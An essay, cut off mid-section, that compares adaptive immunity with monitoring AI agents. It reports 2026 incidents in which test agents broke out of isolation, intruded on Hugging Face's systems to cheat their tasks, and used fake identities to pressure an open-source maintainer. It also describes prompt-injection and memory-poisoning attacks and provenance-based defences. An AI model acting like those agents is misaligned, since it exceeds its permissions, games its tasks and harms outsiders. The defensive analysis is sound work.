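# What adaptive immunity teaches about defending against misbehaving AI agents

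## How adaptive immunity works and what a monitor of AI agents must do

The adaptive immune system is the part of a vertebrate's defences that changes with experience. It consists mainly of white blood cells called lymphocytes. Each lymphocyte carries many copies of a single receptor, a surface protein that binds to some molecular shapes but not to most others. When a receptor binds to part of a virus, the lymphocyte can multiply, help to end the infection and leave descendants that respond faster the next time. An antigen is any molecule that such a receptor can recognise, and an epitope is the small part of the antigen that the receptor binds to.

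Computer scientists have borrowed ideas from the adaptive immune system since the 1990s, at first to protect computers from intruders and lately to oversee AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools (running code, sending messages, moving files) over many steps. A monitor is a program, model or person that watches an agent's inputs, actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or intervene. The immune system and a monitor both have to pick out a few dangerous events from many harmless ones, without a full list of the dangerous ones in advance. Whether a particular immune mechanism would also work in a monitor depends on how that mechanism works.

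### The course of one infection

The early stages of an ordinary infection are hard to study because nobody knows exactly when the virus arrived. To avoid this problem, researchers in London put a small, measured dose of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, into the noses of 34 healthy young adults who had no antibodies to it. Eighteen developed a sustained infection. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* (Lindeboom, Worlock and colleagues, 2024) followed 16 of the volunteers over time by analysing their individual cells, and showed that much happens before adaptive immunity plays any large part.

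A virus first has to get past barriers such as skin and mucous membranes. It then meets the innate immune system, a set of cells and proteins that react to broad signs of infection and need no earlier contact with the particular germ. Seven of the 16 volunteers never tested positive, but within days one type of inflammatory cell became scarcer in their blood and a type of rapid-response cell switched on. Three more had only scattered, borderline positive tests, and immune cells gathered in their noses on day 1. In the six with sustained infections, this began on day 5. The early response may have stopped the virus in the three with borderline tests, but the groups are so small that the timing is only suggestive.

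In the six, the activity of interferon, a chemical signal that puts cells into an antiviral state, peaked in the blood on day 3 and became widespread in the nose on day 5. Symptoms mostly began on day 4. The number of infected cells peaked on day 7. Just 4% of the infected cells held 67% of the detected viral genetic material.

The T cells that would respond most precisely to this virus existed before it arrived. T cells are lymphocytes whose receptors recognise protein fragments displayed on other cells. Each developing T cell builds its receptor genes by cutting and joining inherited DNA segments at random. The receptor has two chains, alpha and beta. For the alpha chain, the cell joins one of about 45 "V" segments to one of about 50 "J" segments. For the beta chain, it joins one of 48 V, one of 2 "D" and one of 13 J segments. Enzymes also delete some DNA letters and insert others at every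 joint.

Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, multiply these options out and get 7.7 × 10^46 possible DNA sequences. Most of those are so improbable that the total means little, so they also estimate the probability that two independently generated receptors are the same, which comes to 4.8 × 10^−14. The inverse, about 2 × 10^13, is the effective size of the pool, meaning the number of equally likely receptors that would produce matches at the same rate. A person has only about 10^11 naive T cells (T cells that have not yet met their antigen), so the body can hold only a small sample of the receptors it could make.

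Sodi and colleagues estimate that the sample still contains more than 100 million distinct receptors, which works out to an average of about 1,000 cells per receptor. Cells that share a receptor form a clone, and clones differ greatly in size. A few naive clones appear to exceed 100,000 cells, while most are too rare to measure. Random assembly also produces cells whose receptors bind the body's own molecules, and negative selection discards some of these cells before they enter service.

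T cells can check other cells for viruses inside them only because those cells constantly display samples of their contents on their surface, attached to carrier proteins called MHC molecules. *Inborn errors of immunity affecting the MHC class I pathway* describes the steps. The proteasome, a protein-cutting complex, chops up a sample of the proteins inside the cell. A transporter moves the fragments, called peptides, into a separate compartment, where enzymes trim them, usually to 8 to 10 amino acids. Helper proteins then load each peptide onto an MHC class I molecule, and the pair travels to the cell surface. Every cell with a nucleus does this, whether it is healthy or infected.

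*How the Immune System Recognizes the Myriad of Antigens* describes a parallel route for material from outside the cell, in which specialised cells engulf foreign matter, digest it and display the pieces on MHC class II molecules. CD8 T cells recognise class I displays and kill infected cells, while CD4 T cells recognise class II displays and mostly coordinate the response of other cells.

Very few T cells can recognise any one displayed peptide. The measurements that Sodi and colleagues collect range from 0.1 to 500 per million naive cells. One receptor can recognise several epitopes, a property called cross-reactivity, and this stretches the coverage, but the matching cells are still far too rare to clear an infection. They have to multiply first. Pyo, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*, measured this in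 ten of the infected volunteers, with blood samples every day for two weeks. They described each clone's share of all T cells, f, at time t with one curve:

f(t) = 2P / (e^(−(t − T)/a) + e^((t − T)/b))

Here T is the time when growth gives way to decline, P is the clone's share at that moment, and a and b set the speed of growth and of decline. The clone grows exponentially long before T, when the first term in the denominator dominates, and shrinks exponentially long after T, when the second term dominates. The fitted clones doubled about every 8 hours, began to decline at day 9.5 on average and typically reached 1 in 4,000 T cells. After that they halved every two to three days.

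Those figures largely explain why the response takes more than a week. A clone that starts with 1,000 cells and grows to 1 in 4,000 of the body's roughly 4 × 10^11 T cells must double about 17 times. At 8 hours per doubling, that takes between five and six days, on top of the time before the first matching cell meets its peptide.

In the volunteers whom Lindeboom and colleagues followed, activated T cells peaked on day 10, at about the same time as detectable virus cleared. This timing does not prove that T cells cleared the virus, but antibodies, the other main defense in adaptive immunity, are less likely to explain such early clearance. *Rapid synchronous type 1 IFN and virus-specific T cell responses* reports that in other first infections antibodies lagged one to two weeks behind T cells. Activated regulatory T cells, which suppress other immune cells, were most numerous in the nose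 on day 14. Pyo and colleagues found that about 55% of the expanded clones were still detectable by day 28, at roughly a tenth of their peak size. Some of the surviving cells were probably memory cells, which allow a faster response to a second infection.

### What a monitor can observe and do

A monitor of AI agents starts with better information than a T cell has. Every file the agent reads and every command it issues passes through ordinary software, which can log them all in order, often with the reasoning the model writes as it works. The log still has gaps, because the written reasoning may omit some of what shaped an action, and a command may set off unrecorded events on other machines.

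From mildest to most drastic, a monitor can let an action pass, refer it to a person, block it, withdraw a permission, suspend the agent or shut down every related run. Checking an action before the agent takes it causes delay, but can prevent harm that a later check could only limit.

SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work, over five months. It reviewed them after the fact. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of these conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

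So even if all of those alerts had been genuine, the monitor would have found misbehaviour in fewer than one in every 10,000 trajectories. The base rate is the share of examined trajectories that contain real misbehaviour. Here it looks very low, at least for misbehaviour that the monitor can detect.

A monitor can raise an alarm over something harmless (a false positive) or let real misbehaviour through (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues point out in *Challenges in cybersecurity* that bodies and computers both face this problem. Most of what enters either one is harmless (food, e-mail, software updates), fighting harmless arrivals can do as much harm as admitting dangerous ones, and a change that reduces one kind of error often increases the other.

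False alarms are also easier to count than missed cases, because reviewers can check the alerts they receive, but a missed case produces no alert. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This suggests that the monitor catches the sort of misbehaviour employees notice, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour both the monitor and the employees missed.

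### Hijacking, misconduct and spread

An agent can go wrong because an outsider takes control of it. The most common route is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that the agent reads and the agent treats the text as an instruction. Good training does not remove the danger. Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, stress that an agent with well-chosen values can still act on a false entry that an attacker has put in its stored memory. The counterpart in the body is infection, in which foreign material redirects a cell's own machinery.

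An agent can also misbehave with no outsider involved. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer caught the code and refused it.

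Nobody had instructed the agent to do this; it was trying to complete the exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The rate of ten runs in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. The runs do show that serious misconduct can arise without any foreign text for a monitor to find. Such misconduct is more like cancer, in which the dangerous cells are the body's own, than like infection.

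The same incident shows that misconduct can go unnoticed for days. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitor built to watch the exercise while it was under way.

Misbehaviour can also pass between agents. One agent in the exercise left accounts, files and public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. It also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. Planting such an instruction is misconduct by the sender, and if it works, the receiver is hijacked. A monitor that follows one agent at a time might record these as two unrelated events.

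Shen and colleagues place outside attack and internal drift on a single continuum from "non-self" to "self". This obscures a distinction that is useful for building a monitor, because the two leave different evidence. A hijacking leaves a foreign instruction somewhere in the agent's input, and software can record where each piece of input came from. When misconduct starts in the agent itself, a monitor can judge only the agent's behavior. Misconduct that spreads between agents shows up in the traffic between them, so a monitor has to cover several agents to detect it.

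### Where the comparison came from

In *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (1997), Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest started from the premise that nobody can verify a working computer system once and for all, because security policies, programs and settings all contain mistakes and people keep changing them. They were interested in the vertebrate body because it achieves decent security with unreliable parts. It makes errors, yet it keeps most people alive for 70 years or more.

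They drew eleven design principles from it. Four concern structure. Detectors should work without central control, different layers should back one another up, no component should be indispensable, and any component can be attacked, including the defenders. Four concern detection. The system should react to unfamiliar events as well as known ones, accept imperfect detectors, keep changing which detectors are in use, and judge a program by its behaviour instead of by a secret such as a password. Under the other three, systems should differ so that one weakness does not expose them all, responses should be automatic, and defences should multiply when attacks do.

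In one of their sketches, small "lymphocyte" programs, each with randomly generated detectors and a limited lifetime, would check the other programs on a computer and slow, suspend, restart or kill any that behaved abnormally. Instead of peptides, they would examine short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A 1996 system had already learned normal behaviour by direct observation, with no database of known attacks. Schrom and colleagues count it among the field's successes but note that those successes are now decades old.

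Somayaji and colleagues also stated the main limit of their idea, which is that the immune system evolved for survival, while computer security aims for confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and correctness. Survival depends on integrity and availability but very little on the other three. The immune system does not protect secrets, and it has no written specification against which anyone could prove it correct. A designer who copies it may reproduce these gaps without noticing, or overlook a better solution that has no biological model. The gap is wide for AI agents, because an agent with access to private files can do its worst damage by disclosing them while every machine keeps running normally.

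The comparison has returned with AI agents. The Agent-Native Immune System that Shen and colleagues propose places defences inside the agent's own working loop as well as around it, in six layers:

| Layer | Bodily counterpart | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Hardware trust root | DNA integrity and repair | Chip-level proof of identity, secure start-up |
| L1 Barrier immunity | Skin, mucous membranes | Input cleaning, restricted environments, gateways |
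| L2 Innate cognitive defence | Macrophages, natural killer cells | Fixed rules, known attack patterns, baselines of normal behaviour |
| L3 Adaptive tool defence | T cells, B cells, antibodies | New defences made in response to unfamiliar attacks |
| L4 Ecological governance | Surveillance within tissues | Audits of messages and trust between agents |
| L5 Collective immunity | Memory cells, vaccination | Defences shared among agents |

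The adaptive part works as a loop. The agent's self-audit detects an anomaly, groups similar failures and proposes several small defensive changes, which the designers call vaccines. A vaccine may be a plain rule or a light adjustment to the model's internal workings. A "Thymus Simulator" then tests each candidate on a collection of harmless behaviour and rejects any that blocks too much of it. The system deploys and stores the vaccines that pass, and shares them with other agents.

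The limit on wrongful blocking, typically 1% to 5%, is a maximum false positive rate with a biological name. Shen and colleagues ask that vaccines that adjust the model stay under this limit both individually and combined, because ten independent vaccines that each block 1% of harmless actions would together block nearly 10%. Schrom and colleagues similarly argue that any added layer is another opportunity to block something harmless.

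Shen and colleagues call their design "not merely a metaphor", and it does include definitions, a procedure and proposed measures. But it has no results yet. They describe it as a conceptual framework and have run no large-scale experiments on its false alarms, its speed or how long attackers would need to evade it. Several components, such as restricted environments and fixed rules, are ordinary security practice and can be judged on their existing record. For now, the case for the adaptive loop depends on how good the analogy is.

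### When a lesson carries over

Schrom and colleagues offer a framework for judging such analogies one at a time. The first step is to describe the context, including what the defender is protecting, what the attacker wants, which third parties are involved and the scale of events. The second is to sort defences into five layers: avoiding exposure, blocking entry, detecting an attack, reducing the harm and striking back. The third is to assess how the defence performs as attackers adapt, in the worst case and when circumstances change.

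Malaria shows why adaptive immunity needs other layers of defense. The human immune system can rarely clear the parasite completely, but insecticide-treated bed nets significantly reduce the risk of infection by preventing the mosquito bites that transmit it. AISI drew a similar lesson from its incident. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and it is also tightening control over internet access.

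An immune mechanism works because the body's problem has certain features, and its lesson applies to AI agents when monitoring them has the same features. The three most important features are the information the defender has, the harm each kind of error does, and the way the opponent changes.

The first thing to consider is what information the defender has, because it can make a mechanism unnecessary. Random receptors work well when nobody can predict what the next germ will look like and molecular shape is the only clue. If software can record that an instruction arrived in a stranger's e-mail, a monitor doesn't need to infer from the wording that the instruction is foreign.

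Researchers disagree about how serious errors are. Schrom and colleagues think the 1997 contrast between survival and the wider aims of security is overdrawn. They argue that an immune system also has to save energy and leave other organs alone, and that a security product's many aims all serve its continued use. That may be true for whoever makes the defence, but it is less convincing for the people the defence is supposed to protect. The credit bureau Equifax is still in business after a 2017 breach leaked the information of 147 million people. Bodies can also tolerate mistakes that organisations cannot, because bodies routinely replace lost cells, while an organisation cannot replace a disclosed secret. Somayaji and colleagues accepted that a network could sacrifice its machines the way a body sacrifices cells only if most of the machines were interchangeable.

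Opponents also differ in how they change. Germs vary at random, and selection keeps the variants that spread. Human attackers can rehearse in private and launch only the version that works, so they adapt faster than the defender. Germs also adapt faster than the defender, but for other reasons. An agent that misbehaves on its own does not reproduce, and its dispositions change mainly when a developer trains a new model. But unlike a virus, it can reason about an obstacle and change its approach within a single run.

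The test can also separate the parts of a single mechanism that suit AI agents from those that don't. MHC display gives T cells a sample of what a cell is really making, whatever state the cell is in. That principle suits AI agents well, because a log kept by outside software does not depend on the agent's own account of its work. The short length of the sample does not suit them. It reflects the size of an MHC class I molecule, which fits eight to ten amino acids. A monitor that read an agent's work in pieces that short would lose the order of events, and a harmful plan may consist entirely of steps that look harmless individually.

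## Separating trusted instructions from outside content

The designer of a monitor must first decide what it should react to. For several decades, most immunologists thought the immune system reacts to whatever is foreign. That theory proved too simple for the body, but it fits one problem with AI agents unusually well, because the software around an agent can often establish whether the user wrote an instruction the agent reads.

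### Burnet's theory of self and non-self

In 1949 the scientists Frank Macfarlane Burnet and Frank Fenner proposed that animals do not make antibodies against their own molecules because the immune system learns what counts as self before birth, from the molecules it encounters during development. *Transplant Tolerance, Not Only Clonal Deletion* describes two observations that supported the idea. Non-identical twin calves that share a placenta exchange blood in the womb, and each calf keeps producing its twin's red blood cells for life. Mice infected with a virus in the womb made no antibodies to it, while mice infected after birth eliminated it.

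Peter Medawar and his colleagues later produced this kind of tolerance experimentally. Burnet (1960) dated the birth of a "new immunology" to that work in *Immunological recognition of self*, the lecture he gave when he and Medawar shared the Nobel Prize. By then Burnet had also proposed the clonal selection theory, in which antigens make matching lymphocytes multiply and the body deletes or disables those that match its own molecules. Duhamel and Salzet (2025), in *Self or nonself*, credit this one theory with explaining why immune responses are specific, why they leave a memory and why they normally spare the body. The theory also assumed that the body eliminates germs because they are foreign. According to *Immunological Paradigms, Mechanisms, and Models*, immunologists took this assumption for granted for three decades.

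In this theory, the immune system treats anything that was present early enough as self, whatever its origin. A calf's immune system accepts its twin's blood cells for this reason, even though they are genetically foreign. The body has to work this way because no trusted authority labels its molecules, and a T cell can only test whether a displayed fragment fits its receptor. Cells do have a separate route for displaying material from outside, which is the closest thing to a record of origin. But an infected cell makes viral proteins itself, so it displays their fragments among its own.

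### How a provenance label works

An agent's model receives the user's request, web pages, e-mails, tool results and its own earlier notes as one long stream of text. It is vulnerable to prompt injection because, like a T cell, it has to judge what it receives by content alone. The surrounding software can also use the source of each piece of text, because it received the user's message through one channel and fetched the web page through another.

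Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, builds a defence on this. As each message arrives, the software attaches a provenance label, a tag that records where the message came from. The four labels are user, tool, self (the agent's own earlier reasoning) and retrieved (documents the agent has looked up). The software assigns the label from the channel, before the model reads anything. The designer then ranks the labels by trust and sets a minimum level for each kind of action. When a message would lead to an action, a gate compares the two:

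accept message m if P(m) ⪰ τ, otherwise reject it

Here P(m) is the message's label, τ is the minimum label for that action, and ⪰ means "at least as trusted as". Deleting a file, for example, requires either a tool label or the user's approval through a separate, authenticated route. The agent's own reasoning can never authorise an irreversible action.

Banu proves that no choice of words can get a message past this gate, because the gate checks only the message's label, and the label depends only on the channel the message arrived through. A hostile e-mail that imitates a system notice is therefore treated like any other e-mail. The proof assumes that the attacker controls what a message contains but not which channel it arrives through. A hostile document could still distract the agent or distort its answer, even though it could not authorise a deletion.

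Banu compares provenance labels to MHC molecules, which he calls "identity cards". The comparison overstates what MHC molecules do. They do not certify where a fragment came from, which is the only reason a provenance label is useful.

The ranking of labels needs more care than the proof does. Banu's cautious default trusts tools above everything else, including the user. That makes sense for a calculator, but a tool that fetches web pages returns whatever strangers have written on them. Banu acknowledges that an attacker can exploit a trusted channel. His sample code also gives a middle level of trust to content that passes a format check. The proof does not cover this increase in trust because the check examines content, and a harmful instruction can be correctly formatted.

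### How an agent loses track of a source

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task has to summarise its work so far, discard the original and continue from the summary. Banu recommends this as routine maintenance and likens it to autophagy, the process by which cells digest their own waste. But if the software labels the summary as the agent's own writing, that label also covers anything in it that came from a stranger's web page. One of Banu's suggested rankings, meant for hostile environments, places the agent's own notes above retrieved documents in trustworthiness, so a retrieved instruction would gain authority just by being included in a summary labelled this way.

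*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) measured a closely related failure in the summarising components of nine open-source coding agents. In five of them, the software discards its reliable record of who said what before the model writes the summary. Planted outside text then reappeared as an instruction from the user in 87% to 100% of tests. This never happened in the other four, which keep the source of each message in a separate field. The five agents' software caused the failure, not the models, by discarding information that T cells lack.

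Agents acted on the false instruction roughly 20% to 40% of the time when their context was nearly full, and in three of six runs in a small live trial of one complete product. Dabirsiaghi also compared ways to repair the damage. Warning the model about injected text stopped only 13% to 25% of cases. Ordinary code that checked each instruction in the summary against the user's real messages caught 77% and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. The 2% figure comes from only four sessions, and nobody has yet tested the check against an attacker who knows about it. Keeping the labels in the first place is simpler and more reliable.

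The same thing can happen over weeks in agents with long-term memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, while doing research, reads a web page containing an instruction to send customer data to an outside address, and saves a note in its own words. When the subject comes up in a later session, the agent finds what looks like its own harmless note and follows it. A monitor that inspects the note detects no sign that it came from outside content.

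### Binding authority to origin

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, state the principle that such an agent breaks: a summary may preserve information, but it must not raise the information's authority. They make this precise for each claim q in a stored memory:

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q

Xu and colleagues rank the authority of sources in six levels, from unknown up to the system itself. Reading requires only the authority of an external source, while sending, buying or changing a password requires the user's recorded confirmation. If a note combines the user's wishes with a line from a web page, it has only the web page's authority wherever it relies on that line, unless there is a recorded approval for that particular action and target. The authority labels are stored in fields that the model cannot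 write to, so writing "user-confirmed" in a note does not raise its authority.

The rule was tested on memories that language models had written. In one set of 30 attacks, an unprotected agent carried out the unauthorised action 93% of the time. With the rule in force, it never did, and it still carried out all 12 legitimate actions that the user had confirmed. Blocking every attack is less impressive than it looks, because an attack in these tests is by definition an action the user has not confirmed, and the rule blocks exactly those actions.

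In one variation, notes mentioned their sources in words but no gate enforced them, and agents remained about as vulnerable as before. In another, a gate without reliable labels stopped the attacks but also blocked the confirmed actions. With 20% of the labels removed, no attacks succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions got through. Wrong labels were worse than missing ones, since about 9% of attacks succeeded when 10% of confirmations were forged.

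Louck's version, origin-bound authority, follows the same principle and adds a way for outside information to become trusted. The software fixes an item's authority when the agent stores it. Outside content cannot authorise actions, the agent's own notes can inform but not authorise them, and content from the user or a trusted tool can do both. Anything derived from outside content keeps the outside label, even if it is the output of a trusted tool. An outside value, such as a supplier's new bank account number, can be used in a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact payment. The user's approval works once and lapses if the recipient or the amount changes.

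Louck compared this with other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies. The table gives the results as percentages. In the disguised attacks, the content no longer had a visible link to its outside source when the agent used it.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Disguised attacks that succeed | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed without asking the user |
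|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracing what a note derives from | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Access controls that assume a clean memory | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Better tuning would not have fixed the defence that judges content, because the hostile notes and the harmless ones read alike. Louck ran a model as a judge at a range of thresholds and found that it stopped every disguised attack only when it also blocked every legitimate action. At the thresholds that let all legitimate actions through, at least 26% of the attacks succeeded. Newer models may resist more of these attacks unaided, but the result for origin-bound authority should not depend on the model, because the gate is ordinary code that runs outside it.

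The guarantee is that no outside item can cause a consequential action without independent confirmation or the user's approval. An automated check of all 3,270 reachable states confirmed this for a small version of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand. The guarantee depends on correct labels and on the software identifying which stored item each action relies on. That is easy when an account number passes unchanged from a note into a payment form, but hard when the model assembles the number from several fragments. The guarantee does not cover answers, so a false web page can still mislead the agent about a fact.

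Each decision takes only about a millionth of a second of computing time. The larger burden is on the user, who has to approve every legitimate action that rests on outside information without two trusted confirmations (last column of the table). We don't know how often two such sources exist in everyday work. No one has measured how carefully people read the twentieth request of the day either, and a user who approves everything provides no protection. The sources must also be independent. When Louck let an attacker control two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third brought this back to zero.

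### Foreign is not the same as harmful

Burnet's theory has difficulty explaining why the body accepts some foreign things. People eat foreign proteins every day, a fetus carries its father's genes as well as its mother's, and the gut is full of bacteria. Duhamel and Salzet add that small numbers of genetically foreign cells can persist in adults for years. *The danger theory* discusses a rival account in which signs of damage, rather than foreignness, trigger the immune response. Some plants even reverse the usual rule by blocking their own pollen and accepting pollen from other plants, which prevents inbreeding. Duhamel and Salzet still consider the distinction between self and foreign a useful approximation in cases such as the acute rejection of a transplant.

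Agents depend on foreign material even more than bodies do. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger wrote. An agent that refused all outside instructions would be safe from prompt injection but of little use. When Louck's experiments removed the route by which outside information can become trusted, attacks still failed, but agents completed only 77% of tasks, down from 96%.

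So a provenance label should limit what a piece of text can authorise, while leaving the agent free to read and use it. The installation guide can tell the agent which steps to take, but permission for the risky ones has to come from the user. If the user says "follow the guide" and one step sends data to the program's maker, the label shows that the step came from outside, but the agent still has to judge whether the user's instruction covers it. A request can also be harmful even when its label correctly shows that it came from the user.

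### The case for barriers and fixed rules

Some researchers on artificial immune systems (software modelled on immunity) think their field copied the wrong part of the immune system. In *Biological Inspiration for Artificial Immune Systems*, Twycross and Aickelin point out that invertebrates, about 97% of animal species, have no adaptive immune system and rely on innate immunity, as do plants. No known organism has only an adaptive system. In organisms with both, innate cells largely control when the adaptive ones act, so they compare a design based on adaptive immunity alone to a car without a steering wheel. They recommend building the simpler, innate kind of defence first.

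The evidence on prompt injection supports fixed rules, but it depends on what the rule checks. Banu's innate layer includes filters for phrases typical of known attacks, and such filters are fragile. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a content filter cut successful attacks from 93% to 20% on one set of cases while blocking half of the legitimate actions, and it made no difference on a second set with less obvious wording. The gates that worked are also fixed rules, but they check where content came from. Although Banu classes provenance checks as adaptive immunity, a provenance gate learns nothing and keeps no repertoire of detectors, so it is closer to a physical barrier like skin.

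Plants offer a closer model for where to put such a rule. Twycross and Aickelin describe the "guard hypothesis", that some plant proteins detect invaders indirectly, by responding to changes that invaders tend to cause in the plant's own molecules. A defender can likewise put checks on sensitive points, such as payments, passwords and deletions, without having to recognise every possible attack. Xu and colleagues and Louck both take this approach, leaving reading mostly unrestricted and checking the actions that matter.

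The 97% figure counts species, and a species can flourish while most of its members die young, so it is weak evidence that fixed rules can protect a particular computer system. Twycross and Aickelin's own examples also show that varied detectors are useful. Mosquitoes can make more than 30,000 versions of one recognition protein. Lampreys, which lack antibodies, have a separate adaptive system that can produce up to 100 trillion different receptors. If large repertoires evolved by several routes, they probably catch threats that fixed rules miss. For AI agents, the most obvious such threat is misconduct that starts in the agent itself, which can happen even when trusted instructions and outside content are all labeled correctly.

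## Detecting misbehaviour that starts in the agent itself

An agent that goes wrong by itself is usually the operator's own system, logged in with valid credentials and working on a task the operator gave it, so a monitor that reacts only to foreign material would miss it. Immunologists have proposed that the immune system reacts to damage, abrupt change or fast growth rather than to foreignness. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 help show how a monitor based on each idea would perform.

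### The incidents of 2026

In the UK exercise described earlier, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet using access that AISI had given them for downloading tools. AISI found that no agent escaped its sandbox (the isolated virtual computer it worked in) or tried to. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

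Most of the unsanctioned actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The faulty prompt that made the task look impossible only partly explains this, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close and that alert people, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

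OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for a way to pass their tests. This is reward hacking, which means meeting a task's measured goal by cheating instead of doing what was intended. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

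The warning signs accumulated for two months. During training on 12 May, one agent left an unauthorised note for others, and an internal team noticed this kind of activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and resumed testing, because the people in charge did not know what the earlier team had seen. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs only after another alert on 19 July.

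Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which defeated the controls around them, from AISI's agents, which could do more than anyone meant to authorise. Bhushan, who designs access systems for companies, recommends reducing authority each time a person hands a task to an agent, or an agent to a tool, and attaching to every action a record of who delegated it. Under such a rule, permission to download tools would not include permission to write to strangers. But somebody has to think of each limit in advance, and AISI had not thought of this one. A monitor therefore has to judge the behaviour that the rules still allow.

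### Reacting to damage

In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system reacts to danger, whether or not the source is foreign. *An Innate Sense of Danger* (Matzinger, 2002) lists observations that are hard to explain with Burnet's theory of self and non-self. The immune system doesn't attack the new proteins that the body makes at puberty or that a breast makes when it starts producing milk. Healthy people carry lymphocytes that can react to their own DNA and nerve proteins. Many foreign proteins provoke little response unless a vaccine maker adds an irritant called an adjuvant.

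Matzinger's explanation centres on antigen-presenting cells, which take up material and display it to T cells. A first immune response cannot begin without these presenting cells, and they stay inactive until stressed or damaged tissue sends an alarm signal. When a cell bursts, it spills molecules that are usually hidden inside, and these act as the alarm. A cell that dies in an orderly way normally doesn't raise it, because its contents stay sealed in until other cells clear it away.

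Some experiments support this. *The danger theory* describes work in mice in which burst cells activated antigen-presenting cells, but cells that had died in an orderly way did not. Injured cells also release uric acid, which strengthens the response of killer T cells when researchers inject it together with an antigen. Removing the uric acid weakened the response.

The same review criticises the model as a general theory. (The philosopher Thomas Pradeu, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote a rival theory.) Some bacterial molecules trigger an immune response without any damage. Matzinger blamed the surgeon's cuts for the rejection of transplants, but surgeons cut just as much when they graft a patient's own skin, and the body accepts those grafts. Immune cells also cause much of the tissue damage seen in infections, so if damage always triggered a response, each response would trigger another.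 The word "danger" is also a problem, because explaining hay fever by saying that the immune system mistakes harmless pollen for a danger makes the theory true by definition.

A monitor built on this model would watch for harm, such as failed services, deleted files, unexpected spending, data leaving the network or complaints from outsiders, regardless of whose credentials the agent used. Such signals played a part in both incidents, but they came late. AISI noticed the unusual data transfer three days after the behaviour began, and OpenAI's outage came 53 days after the first unauthorised note. Some harm never shows up as damage, because a private file looks the same after an agent has copied it.

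Monitoring what agents do and write can give an earlier warning. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI has used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring. In Matzinger's model, stressed cells can also give early warning by sending signals while they are still alive. For an agent, the closest equivalents are refused requests, repeated failures and unusual load, but an honest agent stuck on a hard problem produces all of these too.

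Two of the objections from biology are also useful warnings for engineers. Suspending an agent can break other people's work and set off error messages, so a monitor that counts errors has to exclude errors caused by its own responses. Its designers also need to write down what counts as damage before they switch it on. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* observes that designers who use the danger theory still have to tell danger from non-danger, much as the older theory required them to tell self from non-self.

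### Reacting to abrupt change

Pradeu, Jaeger and Vivier (2013), in *The speed of change*, argue that an immune response starts when the molecules that immune cells encounter suddenly differ from the ones they are used to. Under this discontinuity theory, the response depends on how fast the quantity of an antigen changes, where the antigen appears and how unusual its structure is, but not on whether it comes from outside the body.

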